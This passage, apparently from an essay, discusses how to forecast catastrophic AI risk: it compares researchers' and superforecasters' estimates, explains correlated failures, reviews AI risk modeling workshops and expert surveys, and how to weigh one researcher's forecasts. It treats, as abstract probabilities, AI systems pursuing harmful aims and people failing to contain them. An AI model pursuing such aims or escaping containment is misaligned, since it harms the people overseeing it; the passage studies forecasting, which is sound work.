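| | Systems arrive | Pursue harmful aims | People fail to contain them | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk researchers | 90% | 50% | 20% | 9% |
| Superforecasters | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Each part from the chosen group | 90% | 50% | 5% | 2.3% |

For the last row, the reader took the 50% from the AI risk researchers and the final 5% from the superforecasters. If she also took the superforecasters' figure for harmful aims, the risk would fall from 2.3% to 0.2%, so most of the weight she gives to years of immersion is in that column.

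For arrival dates, asking each person for a range of years with probabilities is better than asking for a single year. Cooke (2026) finds in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that a few wild guesses can ruin an average of single-number forecasts, and that adding more experts can make the average worse.

Multiplying the probabilities of separate events can understate the risk if the events have a common cause. Suppose advanced AI has an even chance of being hard to control. If it is hard, harmful aims and failed containment each have an 80% chance. If it is easy, they each have a 10% chance. A forecaster who estimates them separately will give each 45% and multiply to get about 20%. But the chance of both is 32.5%, because they tend to happen together. The forecaster should have multiplied the 45% chance of harmful aims by the chance that containment fails *given* that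 systems have already pursued those aims, which is 72%.

This is difficult when different groups supply different parts of the estimate. A superforecaster who thinks AI is very unlikely to have harmful aims has to imagine a world where it does, then estimate how well people would cope. If she imagines today's world with one badly behaved system added, she will probably underestimate the risk.

The same problem affects professional risk models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate such dangers. In one current approach, modelers choose a scenario such as a cyberattack and divide it into the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. They estimate these from historical data, then ask experts how much an AI system with a given benchmark score would change each one.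 Most models treat the parts as independent, though an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Modeling these connections is hard because ten quantities form 45 pairs.

Models like this also cover only the scenarios somebody thought to include, so workshop participants suggested treating many of the results as lower bounds. But splitting the future into scenarios can make estimates too high. When Tetlock divided Quebec's future into many detailed scenarios, his experts' probabilities added up to far more than 100%.

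The workshop didn't settle who should supply the estimates. Participants considered specialists the most valid source, but few people know both AI and a subject such as biological weapons. They thought good generalist forecasters might do as well on some questions, but left open whether this applies to technical ones, such as how much an AI system would help with a particular step of an attack. Some modelers ask language models to play the part of experts. Jackson and colleagues point out that this is circular, since it uses AI systems to judge the danger of similar systems.

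Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to estimate harm only from the kinds of risk they knew about, which left between 34 and 163 experts for each kind. The researchers wanted specialists because they doubted that generalists could tell 24 technical risks apart. They concede that their experts have no record of accurate forecasts and may be especially worried about the risks they study. Experts could qualify with two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research, so the results don't show what much longer immersion adds.

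### Judging one researcher

Suppose someone who has studied AI risk for fifteen years puts the chance of extinction at 20%. Her estimate adds little if it is just one more from a group whose errors are strongly correlated. It adds much more if she has evidence or arguments that the others lack. She has had time to find some, but her years of study don't show whether she did.

An AI researcher's scored forecasting record is the best place to start, provided that it covers the kind of claim she is making. Accurate forecasts of benchmark results are a reason to trust her predictions of when capable systems will arrive, but a much weaker reason to trust her view of whether people could contain them. Forecasts of unlikely AI incidents would be more relevant, but Brier scores barely differ between small probabilities. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for catastrophes. If an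 incident happened, a forecaster who had given it a 1% chance would get a logarithmic score of 4.6, and one who had given it 0.1% would get 6.9 (lower is better).

Her past revisions are also informative if she recorded them at the time. They should follow the evidence and be larger when the evidence was more surprising. A long series of revisions in the same direction is a bad sign, since someone who expects to raise her estimate again next year should raise it now. Postponing the date of a disaster several times without becoming less sure that it will happen is also a bad sign.

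A specialist should be able to state the case against her view well enough that her opponents would accept the summary. If she can't, she probably hasn't considered it properly, and her years of study may have covered only one side. But passing this test doesn't make her right, since both sides in the 2023 project could do it and their estimates still differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

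Finally, she should have made some predictions that could have proved wrong. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools make "reputational bets", in which each side says beforehand how likely a result is and how much it would change its mind. Suppose she gave a 70% chance to a particular kind of dangerous behavior appearing in tests by a certain date, and skeptics gave it 20%. If the behavior appeared, that would favor her view by 3.5 to 1, and if it didn't, that would favor the skeptics' view by about 2.7 to 1. A correct prediction that AI would get better at mathematics is much weaker evidence for her view, because most skeptics expected that too.
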